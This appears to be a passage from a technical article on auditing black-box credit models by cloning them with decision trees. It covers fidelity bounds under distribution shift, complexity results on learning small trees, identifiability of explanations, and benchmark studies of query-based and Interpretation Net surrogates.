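This guarantee covers only the distribution that the queries came from. Let $D$ be the set of all inputs on which the clone and the original disagree. The chance that a query falls in this set is $P_Z(D)$, which the outsider can measure. The chance that a real input falls in it is $P_{\text{op}}(D)$, where $P_{\text{op}}$ is the operating distribution. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. Since $D$ is one such set,

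$$P_{\text{op}}(D) \le P_Z(D) + \text{TV}(P_Z, P_{\text{op}})$$

Real disagreement is therefore at most the measured disagreement plus the distance between the distributions.

Suppose the lender accepts requests for up to 500,000 dollars, but three quarters of its applicants want less than 5,000. About 1 percent of uniform queries will be for these small loans. If the clone is wrong about every small loan and right about everything else, its measured fidelity is 99 percent and its fidelity on real applicants is 25 percent. More uniform queries would only confirm the 99 percent. If the query and applicant distributions differ only in how much weight they give to small loans, the distance between them is 0.74, and the bound gives $0.01 + 0.74 = 0.75$, which is exactly the clone's disagreement rate on real applicants.

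A small tree could easily end up like this, because a question about small loans would raise its measured fidelity by at most one point.

The outsider can't calculate the distance without knowing who applies. The gap between invented and real loans in the Lending Club case implies a distance of at least 0.41, but Unceta and colleagues could measure that gap only because they had the real loans. The bound can also be too loose to help. In the earlier example, where "repay" fills 0.1 percent of the input space, the distance is at least 0.999 if all real applicants are in that region. For a model that acts over time, the clone's own actions also change which inputs it receives.

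A different bound applies if no kind of application is more than $w$ times as common in reality as among the queries. Real disagreement is then at most $w$ times the measured disagreement. In the small-loan case $w$ is 75, so guaranteeing real disagreement below 5 percent requires measured disagreement below 0.067 percent. The outsider still has to justify the value of $w$, for example from published figures on loan sizes.

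### Behavior on one input in a million

If the original does something unusual on a share $p$ of queries, the chance that $n$ independent queries all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the lender's model approves anyone who asks for exactly 417,362 dollars, and queries choose uniformly among a million whole-dollar amounts. Then a million queries miss the behavior with probability

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

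It takes about 3 million queries to reduce the chance of missing the behavior to 5 percent. If the behavior also requires one particular five-digit postcode, the chance of missing it with a million queries rises to 99.999 percent.

Missing the behavior lowers fidelity by only 0.0001 percentage points, too little to notice in the test score. The omission could still matter a great deal, because an applicant who knows the amount can request it every time. Cryptographic results also describe hidden behavior that no efficient querying method would find.

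By the same formula, if $n$ fresh queries produce no disagreement, the outsider can be 95 percent confident that the disagreement rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below the 0.067 percent needed in the small-loan case would take about 4,500 queries without a mismatch, a test that a readable tree will rarely pass.

### What chosen queries add

Learning a model can take far fewer answers if we choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) mention a simple case in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that also applies to the lender. Suppose an application can have any of 30 red flags, and the model outputs "default" if at least one flag from a secret set of ten is present. If each flag independently has an even chance of appearing, on average 1,023 out of 1,024 random applications get "default", and it is hard to tell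 from that answer which flag caused it. But submitting 30 applications, each with a different single flag, identifies the secret set exactly.

This works only because the outsider already knows what form the rule takes. Without that knowledge, the original could give either answer to any application they haven't tried, and there are $2^{30}$ possible applications, about 1.07 billion. A million queries would cover less than 0.1 percent of them. So a finite set of answers can identify a function exactly only if the outsider makes an assumption about it or tries every input.

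In the 1980s Dana Angluin developed a theory of *exact learning*, in which the learner must find the function itself, not an approximation. The learner can use two kinds of query. A *membership query* is an ordinary query like the ones above. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete clone, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies an input on which it is wrong.

An outsider has no such teacher, but random testing can partly replace one. The outsider checks each proposed clone on fresh random queries and treats the first mismatch as the teacher's counterexample. A clone that disagrees with the original on more than a share $\epsilon$ of queries has at most a probability $\delta$ of passing $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ queries without a mismatch. The result is no longer exact, and it again holds only for the distribution the queries are drawn from.

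Someone who holds the original's weights can build a real teacher. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024), a paper on removing redundant trees from a boosted ensemble, uses a search procedure that finds an input where the reduced and original ensembles differ, if there is one. The method corrects the reduced ensemble and searches again until no such input is left. It always finishes, because an ensemble divides the input space into finitely many regions with a constant prediction in each. However, ten trees with eight leaves each can create up to $8^{10}$ regions, about a billion, so the limit on the number of searches is high.

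For decision trees, theorists have worked out much of what membership queries add. In the table, the original is itself a tree with $s$ leaves and $n$ yes-or-no inputs, and the times come from the 2023 paper by Koch and colleagues:

| What the learner has | What it produces | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | A tree, possibly with $n^{O(\log s)}$ leaves | $n^{O(\log s)}$ |
| Random examples and membership queries | A formula with three layers of ANDs and ORs | Polynomial in $n$ and $s$ |
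| Membership queries, uniform inputs | A tree | $\text{poly}(n)\cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$, almost polynomial |

Random examples alone probably can't match the polynomial time that membership queries achieve in the second row. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time method can learn trees with up to $n$ leaves from random examples, even if it can output any kind of model. The proof assumes that "learning with errors", the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations with small random mistakes, is very hard. Much of modern cryptography depends on this problem being hard.

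But the polynomial-time method produces a three-layer formula instead of a tree, and a large formula may be no easier to read than the original model. The method that does produce a tree assumes uniformly distributed inputs, and real applicants aren't distributed that way.

Queries can't easily remove that assumption. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, studied learners that must check their assumption about the input distribution. Such a learner may decline to answer if the data don't fit the assumption, but any model it outputs must be close to the best available. They proved that, even with membership queries, such a learner can't be faster than the fastest learner that knows the distribution and uses only random examples. This makes sense because asking the lender's model about an application doesn't reveal how many people submit applications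 like it.

### The cost of finding a small faithful tree

Even with enough answers, a computer may not be able to turn them into a small tree in a reasonable time. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction as an ensemble on every possible input. Checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is also NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to verify, and most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

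The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a formula, where each condition requires at least one of three things to hold. One can turn a formula with 50 conditions into an ensemble by building a small tree for each condition that votes "true" when the condition holds, then adding 49 trees that always vote "false". The ensemble outputs "true" only if all 50 conditions hold. A tree with a single leaf, "false", is a perfect copy exactly when the formula has no solution, so anyone who could check the copy quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.

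This applies to someone who can see the entire ensemble. An outsider who can only query it can't do better, because someone who sees the ensemble could also run any fast query-based check.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and Vidal and colleagues found provably smallest trees for various real datasets. Their method uses the thresholds inside the ensemble to divide the input space into cells, each with a single prediction. With 10 inputs and 20 thresholds on each, there are $21^{10}$ cells, or about 17 trillion, so the method depends on shortcuts that rule out most possibilities. An outsider can't use it because they don't know the thresholds. An exact tree may also be too deep to read. In the worst case, its depth is the sum of the depths of the ensemble's trees, so 100 trees of depth 3 could require a tree of depth 300. The trees the researchers found were generally much shallower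 than this limit.

Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that two single trees are easy to compare because a computer can go through their leaves. They also describe a compromise in which the clone has to match the original exactly only on plausible inputs. This makes the task smaller but requires knowing which inputs are plausible.

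Finding the smallest tree is also hard when the clone is allowed some errors. Suppose a tree with $s$ leaves can represent the original's behavior, and an outsider with queries and random examples wants a tree of the same size that is nearly always right. Koch and colleagues proved in 2023 that no efficient method can do this for every original and every input distribution, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. The result holds even for some error rate that doesn't shrink as the problem grows.

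The proof uses networks of points joined by lines. A *vertex cover* is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues define a model whose input marks some of the points. The model outputs "yes" only if the marked points are exactly the two ends of one line. A tree for this model can start by checking the points in a vertex cover. If none of them is marked, the answer must be "no", so a smaller cover allows a smaller tree. They then enlarge the model so that the size of the cover largely determines which trees are possible. Anyone who could find the smallest tree could therefore find out how small the network's cover can be.

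Older proofs of this kind worked only for random examples. They hid the solution to a hard problem inside the original, where chosen queries could expose it, as with the ten secret red flags. In the newer proof, answering a query requires only the list of lines, so the answers don't reveal the smallest cover. The result holds even if the learner gets a full description of the original, including one written as a tree, so seeing inside the model would not make the smallest tree easy to find.

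An auditor could probably accept a tree somewhat larger than the smallest. But *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) showed that the task stays NP-hard even if the tree can be twice the smallest size, or any other fixed multiple of it. The proof starts with a small percentage gap between the tree sizes that a method would have to tell apart. It then combines several copies of the model into one that outputs "yes" when an odd number of copies do. Each copy multiplies the gap, so 70 copies turn a gap of 1 percent into a factor of about two.

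### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds on learning trees assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is now known to be false. ETH states that any algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, as Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute ETH, but the algorithm is still far from efficient. NP-hardness results don't depend on ETH, so they still hold.

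*Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) gives the main negative result. Its learner has a complete description of the original, can generate inputs, and knows that some tree with $s$ leaves matches the original on those inputs. This is close to an auditor's situation, because a real lender's model is unlikely to be equivalent to a small tree everywhere. Assuming a randomized version of ETH, the paper proves that even this learner can't always find a good tree in polynomial time, whatever size of tree is allowed. According to *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024), an earlier result by Alekhnovich and colleagues used the same assumption and also put no limit on the tree's size.

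| What is hard | Who it applies to | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a tree against an ensemble (Vidal and colleagues) | Anyone, even with the weights | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Finding the smallest tree (Koch and colleagues, 2023) | Anyone, even with the weights | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Finding a tree within a fixed multiple of the smallest (Koch and colleagues, 2024) | Learners with queries | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
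| Finding a tree within a factor of $2^{(\log s)^\gamma}$, for any $\gamma < 1$ (Koch and colleagues, 2024) | Learners with queries | No randomized algorithm solves SAT in quasipolynomial time | Stands |
| Finding a good tree of any size in polynomial time (Koch and colleagues, 2022) | Anyone, even with the weights | Randomized ETH | Proof has lost its support |
| Finding a good tree of any size faster than $n^{\Omega(\log s)}$ (Koch and colleagues, 2022) | Anyone, even with the weights | A conjecture about the Set-Cover problem | Open, with weaker evidence |
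| Learning trees from random examples in polynomial time (*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*) | Learners without queries | Learning with errors is very hard | Stands |

NP ≠ RP means that some problems in NP can't be solved efficiently, even by algorithms that make random choices. This is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The new algorithm takes far longer than quasipolynomial time, which is itself longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't refute the assumption about quasipolynomial time either. The Set-Cover conjecture isn't refuted, but the lower bounds Koch and colleagues had used to support it assumed ETH.

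After a widely used assumption has failed, it is reasonable to trust the remaining ones a little less, but the argument for P ≠ NP is better than for many narrower conjectures. An efficient algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, and Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) presents this as a more persuasive reason to doubt that one exists than the many failed attempts to find it. The new algorithm does not have such broad consequences. Fortnow's post explains that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

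The refutation also doesn't provide a fast way to build trees. The proof that building them is hard has failed, but it may still be hard. The 2023 paper described even a subexponential method for finding the smallest tree as unlikely, and this remains plausible. By its reduction, a method that took about $2^{n^{0.4}}$ steps would solve SAT problems of size $n$ in about $2^{n^{0.8}}$ steps, which is much faster than the new algorithm. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* gives another reason to doubt that a fast method exists, since such a method would also solve coding-theoretic problems that are thought to be hard.

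It is now less certain whether an outsider could efficiently find a tree that is moderately larger than necessary. The factor $2^{(\log s)^\gamma}$ grows more slowly than any fixed power of $s$, so the surviving results for queries don't rule out a method that always finds a tree with at most $s^2$ leaves. If the smallest good tree had 8 leaves, such a method could return one with 64. The method would be a big advance in theory, but an auditor might not be able to read the tree it returned.

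### Two programs that always agree

Even if an outsider found a clone that matched the original on every possible input, they would know what the original does but not how it does it, because different procedures can compute the same function.

Two lending programs might look at the same three warning signs: heavy debt, less than two years in the same job, and a missed payment. Program A counts the signs and outputs "default" if at least two are present. Program B first checks only the debt and job signs. If both are present, it outputs "default", and if both are absent, it outputs "repay". If only one is present, it checks for a missed payment and outputs "default" if there was one.

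| Heavy debt | Short time in job | Missed payment | Program A's count | What settles it in program B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | Debt and job | repay |
| no | no | yes | 1 | Debt and job | repay |
| no | yes | no | 1 | Payment history | repay |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | Payment history | default |
| yes | no | no | 1 | Payment history | repay |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | Payment history | default |
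| yes | yes | no | 2 | Debt and job | default |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | Debt and job | default |

No query can distinguish the programs, but they would behave differently if something inside them changed. If a fault made program B treat the debt and job signs as always different, its output would depend only on missed payments. Program A has no comparison step that could fail this way.

A tree clone adds an order of questions that isn't part of the function it copies. The smallest tree that computes this function has six leaves, and there are twelve such trees, because any of the three signs can come first and either of the other two can come next on each branch. All three signs have exactly the same effect on the output, and the order comes from the training algorithm. A tree with heavy debt at the top therefore doesn't show that the lender considers debt first or gives it the most weight.

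*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this problem in statistical terms. An explanation task consists of the weighted questions described earlier, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The task is *identifiable* if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If the questions are the eight possible applications and the permitted explanations are trees with six leaves, twelve explanations tie with zero error.

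The paper separates this from other reasons an explanation can be wrong. More queries made Bastani and colleagues' diabetes trees more alike, and a larger tree would follow a diagonal boundary more closely. Neither can resolve the twelve-way tie, because the outsider has already tried every input and the fit is already perfect.

One remedy is to permit fewer explanations. If the outsider considers only trees that start with debt, four remain, and fixing the order of the other two signs as well would leave one. The paper argues that readers should treat such a restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

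The other remedy is to ask different questions. In the paper's worked example, a system copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals the input. An explanation that keeps only $A$ and sets $B$ to 0 predicts every output correctly, and so does one that keeps only $B$ or one that keeps both. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the one that keeps both, even though the system uses both. It also gives no basis for choosing between $A$ and $B$, because swapping them leaves the system unchanged.

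Setting a part to a chosen value distinguishes the explanations. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1, the system outputs 1 even when the input is 0, but the explanation that keeps only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation that keeps only $A$ in the same way, so only the one with both parts remains. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can't run this test. The paper also shows that when at least one explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. An outsider who asks only about realistic applicants may therefore be left with more clones that fit perfectly than one who tries every input.

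When several explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. For the lending programs, the outsider would report all twelve trees. The order of the questions differs between trees, but every tree outputs "default" exactly when at least two warning signs are present, so the outsider can state that as a fact about the lender's model.

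## Benchmarks that withhold the training data on purpose

An outsider can't check a clone against the lender's real applicants, so researchers test cloning on public datasets instead. They train an original model on one, set its records aside, and build the clone from invented queries alone. Then they count how often the two models agree on the withheld records.

Each clone gets two fidelity scores, one on invented inputs and one on real inputs. The gap between them measures how badly an outsider, who sees only the first score, could misjudge the clone. The test is still easier than the outsider's task, because researchers normally use the withheld records to scale the inputs.

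### Sixty datasets and three kinds of clone

Unceta and colleagues ran this experiment on 60 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare methods. They sorted the datasets alphabetically into six groups of ten and used a different type of original model for each group: AdaBoost (a weighted vote among many very simple classifiers), neural networks, random forests (a vote among many trees), gradient-boosted trees, support vector machines with a straight boundary, and support vector machines with a curved boundary.

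For each original model, they drew a million uniform queries, balanced so that every answer came up equally often. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a random forest on these queries and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The trees grew until each leaf held a single query, so nobody could read them. The experiment tests how well queries can replace training data, not whether the surrogates are readable.

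Comparing the three clones helps to separate two reasons for failure: the clone is too simple to represent the original's boundary, or it has too few queries to learn it. A logistic regression has few parameters to learn but can represent only a straight boundary. An unlimited tree can approximate any boundary if it has queries in every region where the answer might change. The table gives the share of real records on which each clone disagreed with its original.

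| Dataset | Inputs | Original | Tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | Random forest | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Energy use of buildings | 8 | Neural network | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Chess endgames | 36 | Neural network | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | Neural network | 46% | 39% | 32% |
| Fish egg cells | 41 | Straight-boundary SVM | 52% | 0% | 38% |
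| Musk molecules, version 2 | 166 | Straight-boundary SVM | 50% | 0% | 44% |

On the iris and energy datasets, the trees matched their originals almost perfectly, so a million queries contained enough information. The logistic regressions failed because they lacked capacity.

The musk dataset gives the opposite result. The original model has a straight boundary, which a logistic regression can copy by learning 167 numbers, one for each of the 166 inputs plus a constant. A tree splits on one input at a time, and a million queries can be halved only about 20 times before each leaf holds one. A typical path through an evenly split tree therefore uses at most about 20 inputs. The tree agreed with the original on half of the real molecules, the rate expected from random guessing between two answers. Extra capacity wouldn't have helped, because the tree already fitted every query it had.

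All three clones did badly on Connect-4, and the comparison can't separate the two causes there. The network's decision boundary probably curves too much for logistic regression and depends on too many inputs for the trees.

A few of the original models were hardly worth copying. Two gave the same answer for every record, which any clone can match. The neural network trained on congressional votes was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the network that Craven and Shavlik cloned on their version of the task. All three clones matched the 61 percent network on essentially every real record. But 61 percent is also the share of Democrats in the standard dataset, so the network probably answered "Democrat" nearly every time. If it did, the clones' high fidelity means very little.

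### Were the invented scores too pessimistic?

Unceta and colleagues concluded that invented queries generally overstate a clone's real error. They based this on accuracy. If $A_O$ is the original's accuracy and $R_Z$ is the disagreement on invented queries, their estimate of the clone's accuracy is

$$\hat A_C = A_O\,(1 - R_Z)$$

The clones' true accuracy was usually higher than the estimate from invented queries. The proposed explanation is that the estimate includes mistakes on inputs unlike any real record.

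That is part of the reason, but the formula is also biased. It counts the clone as correct only when the original is correct and the clone agrees with it, so it leaves out cases where the clone is right and the original is wrong.

The abalone dataset, in which the task is to sort shellfish into three age groups, shows how much this matters. Rearranging the formula gives the disagreement on the invented queries, $R_Z = 1 - \hat A_C / A_O$. For the logistic regression this is about 43 percent, close to its 41 percent disagreement on real shellfish, so the invented queries gave nearly the right fidelity. But its estimated accuracy was 33 percent, while its true accuracy was 57 percent, the same as the original's.

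Doing the same calculation for other clones gives a mixed picture:

| Dataset | Clone | Disagreement on invented inputs | Disagreement on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Logistic regression | 35% | 12% |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | Logistic regression | 32% | 6% |
| Wine | Logistic regression | 24% | 8% |
| Iris flowers | Logistic regression | 27% | 30% |
| Musk molecules, version 2 | Random forest | 19% | 44% |
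| Fish egg cells | Tree | 21% | 52% |
| Abalone | Tree | 1% | 27% |

Scores on uniform queries underestimated how well some of the logistic regressions matched the original model on real data, and greatly overestimated it for some of the tree-based clones. In the breast cancer data, most patients are probably far from the original's decision boundary, so a clone whose straight boundary cuts across the original's curved one would make many mistakes on uniform queries but few on patients.

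The abalone tree has the reverse problem. Longer abalone are usually also wider and heavier, so real ones occupy a thin strip of the input space. Invented queries that draw each measurement separately rarely land in that strip, so the tree can disagree with the black box in much of it without losing more than a point of fidelity on those queries.

### Small trees on eight confidential-looking datasets

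An auditor needs a smaller tree than the ones in the 60-dataset experiment. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, tested decision trees as explanations of neural networks on eight datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, where an owner might plausibly refuse to share records. They tried three query distributions with 10,000 queries each and repeated every test ten times:

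- a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for every input
- a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- a mixed distribution, which picks a different family of curves at random for each input

They also tested an Interpretation Net, which builds a tree without sending any queries. The table gives the average fidelity of each method's trees on held-out real records.

| Dataset | Interpretation Net | Mixed queries | Uniform queries | Normal queries |
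|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 95.5% | 71.1% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| Medical insurance | 82.7% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| Breast cancer (original) | 97.1% | 83.6% | 39.4% | 31.9% |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 80.4% | 56.4% | 37.9% | 33.4% |
| Heart disease | 73.3% | 74.7% | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7% | 65.4% | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Home loans | 100.0% | 77.1% | 96.9% | 59.8% |
| Credit card default | 75.8% | 69.2% | 74.8% | 34.3% |
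| Mean | 86.2% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 59.7% |

Fidelity varied widely around these averages. On home loans, the mixed queries had a standard deviation of 24 points across runs, so an outsider who built only one clone could have had an excellent one or a very bad one. Sending more than 10,000 queries took longer and didn't raise fidelity.

### How an Interpretation Net works

An Interpretation Net is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. To train one, Marton and colleagues first generate many artificial datasets. For each input feature in a dataset, they pick a family of distributions at random (uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson), choose two random settings for it, and draw values from the resulting distributions. They give half the points one label and half the other. They then train an ordinary network on each dataset and save its weights.

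These saved networks are the training examples for the Interpretation Net. For each question in the tree, the net outputs a probability for each input, and the tree uses the most probable one. It also outputs a separate threshold for each input, because 0.7 might be a sensible place to split one input but useless for another. For each leaf, it outputs a probability for each answer.

Training adjusts the Interpretation Net until its trees agree with the saved networks. Marton and colleagues measure this agreement on the data used to train each saved network, which they have because they generated it. After training, the Interpretation Net needs only a new network's weights to produce a tree.

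This method requires white-box access, so the outsider in the lender's case couldn't use it. The table compares someone who has the weights with someone who has only the model's answers, so it doesn't show that queries are a poor choice for someone who has the weights. The method also works only for original models of one size, because it takes the weights as a list of fixed length.

Its success depends on the artificial datasets resembling real ones. An earlier version trained on simpler datasets, with inputs drawn from a single uniform distribution. Its trees had a mean fidelity of 50.7 percent on the same eight real datasets, well below what uniform queries achieve. Reading the weights removed the need to invent queries for each original model, but the researchers still had to guess what realistic training data look like.

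### A credit-card clone with the wrong first question

Marton and colleagues examined one of the failed clones in detail. The original is a neural network that predicts whether a credit card client will default on the next payment. Its dataset describes 30,000 clients in Taiwan, with 23 inputs covering personal details, bills and payments. The clone, a decision tree built using mixed queries, matched the network on 82.7 percent of invented clients but 25.3 percent of real ones.

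The tree first splits on whether the client paid more than 373,000 Taiwan dollars in one month about half a year earlier. If so, it predicts "no default", however late the client has been with other payments. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much. Of the rest, 29,928 reach one leaf that predicts "default". In total, the tree predicts "no default" for only seven clients.

The bank's network predicts default for only about a quarter of real clients. Someone who trusted the 82.7 percent figure would wrongly conclude that the network relies mainly on large past payments and predicts default for nearly all clients without them. Most of the tree's splits below the first never affect a real client.

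The Interpretation Net's tree relies on whether the client's latest payment was at least three months late. This is a more sensible test, since about 78 percent of all clients avoided default but only 29 percent of those with such a long delay did. Even so, the tree matched the network on just 75.8 percent of real clients.

### Capacity, scaling and class balance

The credit-card clone was much smaller than the trees in the 60-dataset experiment, so limited capacity is a likely cause of the problem. Marton and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial two-input dataset. Most of the real points sit in one small corner, where the network's output changes. A tree trained on invented queries used its few splits on the large empty area instead, and its fidelity on the real points was at most 36.2 percent. The Interpretation Net's tree reached 99.8 percent. With two inputs, 10,000 queries cover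 the space densely, so the clone had enough information about the corner but too few splits to represent it.

Surrogates with more capacity are often more faithful. The researchers repeated their tests with soft decision trees, in which each question combines all the inputs. These trees are harder to read but can represent more complicated boundaries. With uniform queries, mean fidelity rose from 72.8 to 82.8 percent. It rose from 39 to 100 percent on the original breast cancer dataset but fell from 75 to 39 percent on credit card default. The abalone tree in the earlier experiment had no size limit, yet its predictions still differed from the original model's on 27 percent of real shellfish.

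A student with enough capacity to match its teacher may also fail to do so because of how it is trained. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to imitate others, including some with exactly the same design. Those students could have matched their teachers perfectly by learning the same weights, but large differences between their predictions often remained. The researchers traced much of this gap to the training procedure, which failed to find the matching weights. Students closer to their teachers also didn't always predict better. A tree that keeps splitting until it fits every query avoids the training problem.

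Scaling accounts for some of the worst results. Marton and colleagues scaled each input from 0 to 1, so a few clients with enormous payments could set the top of the scale. Most queries would then describe clients with unrealistically large payments. A threshold of 373,000 can divide such queries into two sizeable groups but separate only six real clients from the rest.

The normal queries fit this scale even less well. A standard normal value falls between 0 and 1 about 34 percent of the time. With nine inputs, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 16,000, so a batch of 10,000 queries will often contain no possible case. Normal queries suit the scale Unceta and colleagues used, which is based on each input's real mean and spread, but an outsider may not know those values.

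Class imbalance can also inflate a clone's score on invented queries. The 60-dataset experiment used balanced queries, so a clone that always gave the same one of two answers would score 50 percent. Marton and colleagues describe no balancing, so a clone could score well by repeating whichever answer is common among invented clients, even if it is rare among real ones. This could explain why the credit-card tree scored well on its queries but then predicted "default" for nearly everybody.

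Balancing the queries wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because it controls how many queries get each answer, not where they fall. The musk and abalone clones all learned from balanced queries, and their invented scores were still much too optimistic.

### What a constant answer would have scored

A clone that always gives the same answer is a useful baseline, and we can work out its score for credit card default. The failed tree predicted "default" for all but seven clients and agreed with the network 25.3 percent of the time. The network must therefore have predicted "no default" for about 74.7 percent of clients, so a clone that always predicted "no default" would have agreed with it at that rate. The Interpretation Net's tree scored 75.8 percent, about one point above this baseline, and the average tree from uniform queries was level with it.

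Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, turns this comparison into a score. Let $D_\mu$ be the average squared difference between two models' outputs on inputs from a distribution $\mu$, and let $r$ be a simple reference model. The clone's *target-model skill* is

$$\text{TMS}_\mu = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(f_C, f_O)}{D_\mu(r, f_O)}$$

A clone scores 1 if it matches the original perfectly, 0 if it does as well as the reference, and below 0 if it does worse. Burger's reference always outputs the original's average probability on the inputs used to train the clone. With hard labels coded as 0 and 1, $D_\mu$ is the share of inputs on which the models disagree, and the natural reference always outputs the original's most common answer.

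The constant's score can be estimated for four more of the eight datasets. On the original breast cancer data, two kinds of clone trained on normal queries both scored exactly 31.88 percent in all ten runs. They probably gave the same answer for every input, so always giving the other answer would score 68.1 percent. Similar repeated scores give the other three estimates. The last two columns show the skill of the average tree, with the constant as the reference.

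| Dataset | Estimated fidelity of a constant | Skill, uniform queries | Skill, Interpretation Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (original) | 68.1% | −0.90 | 0.91 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 71.4% | −1.18 | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 60.0% | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7% | −0.84 | 0.00 |
| Credit card default | 74.7% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Uniform queries produced a useful tree for only one of these five datasets. The Interpretation Net did better overall, but its 84.7 percent on cervical cancer probably comes from a tree that predicts the same class for everyone. The failed credit-card tree has a skill of about −1.95.

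An outsider can calculate skill on invented queries, which would expose a clone that has learned only the most common answer. To calculate it on real clients, they would need to know how often the original gives each answer in practice. A lender might publish its approval rate, and an outsider could tell from that alone that something was wrong with a clone that rejects nearly all plausible applicants.

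### Measuring where it matters

Burger distinguishes the *fitting distribution*, which supplies the inputs used to train a clone, from the *evaluation distribution*, which supplies the inputs used to judge it. In the hidden-data benchmarks, the clone is trained on the invented queries and judged on the real records. The distinction also matters for a local clone, even when the same formula generates both sets of inputs.

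Burger trained a neural network on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and chose 50 points very close to its boundary. For each point, Burger fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 randomly shifted copies of the point and tested it on 4,500 more. The average skill was 0.742 over all the test copies, but 0.258 over those less than 0.3 units from the point.

The copies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, so only about 4 percent of them fall within 0.3 units. The overall score is an average over all the copies, so the region that the clone is supposed to explain hardly affects it.

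Burger also checked how many invented inputs were possible. The test used 5,000 altered versions of each of 250 people in a dataset of US census records, with changes to five numerical inputs. When the inputs were altered independently, 72.9 percent of the results were physically impossible, such as a person with a negative age or one who worked more than 168 hours a week. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not reduce the share, which was 73.2 percent.

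Correlations don't help because most people have no capital gains and no capital losses. Adding Gaussian noise to a zero makes it negative half the time, and with two such inputs, at least one will be negative about three quarters of the time. An outsider could avoid this without training data by rejecting negative amounts or leaving most zeros unchanged.

A good fidelity score may also be weak evidence that the explanation is stable. In another experiment on the census data, Burger changed how the altered versions were drawn and refitted the local clones. Their coefficients, which people read as the explanation, changed without a comparable change in fidelity on held-out inputs.

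### Good copies of a model's mistakes

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, warns against treating a faithful clone as a good account of the world. The originals in this study are neural networks that predict numbers, and the clones are linear models. Eshbaugh measures fidelity with a *linearity score*, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the clone accounts for:

$$\lambda(f_O) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_O(x) - f_C(x))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f_O(x))}$$

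This equals target-model skill when the reference always predicts the network's average output. The corresponding measure for accuracy, $R^2$, uses the true values instead of the network's outputs.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the clone had a fidelity of 0.92. Its accuracy was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the real costs. According to Eshbaugh, the clone misses the part of the network's behavior that makes the network more accurate than a linear model.

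That can account for the fall from 0.87 to about 0.78, which is roughly the best a linear model can do on this task. The further fall to 0.67 probably happened because the network makes systematic errors that a linear model can represent, and the clone copied them. This is a drawback for anyone predicting insurance costs, but not for an auditor.

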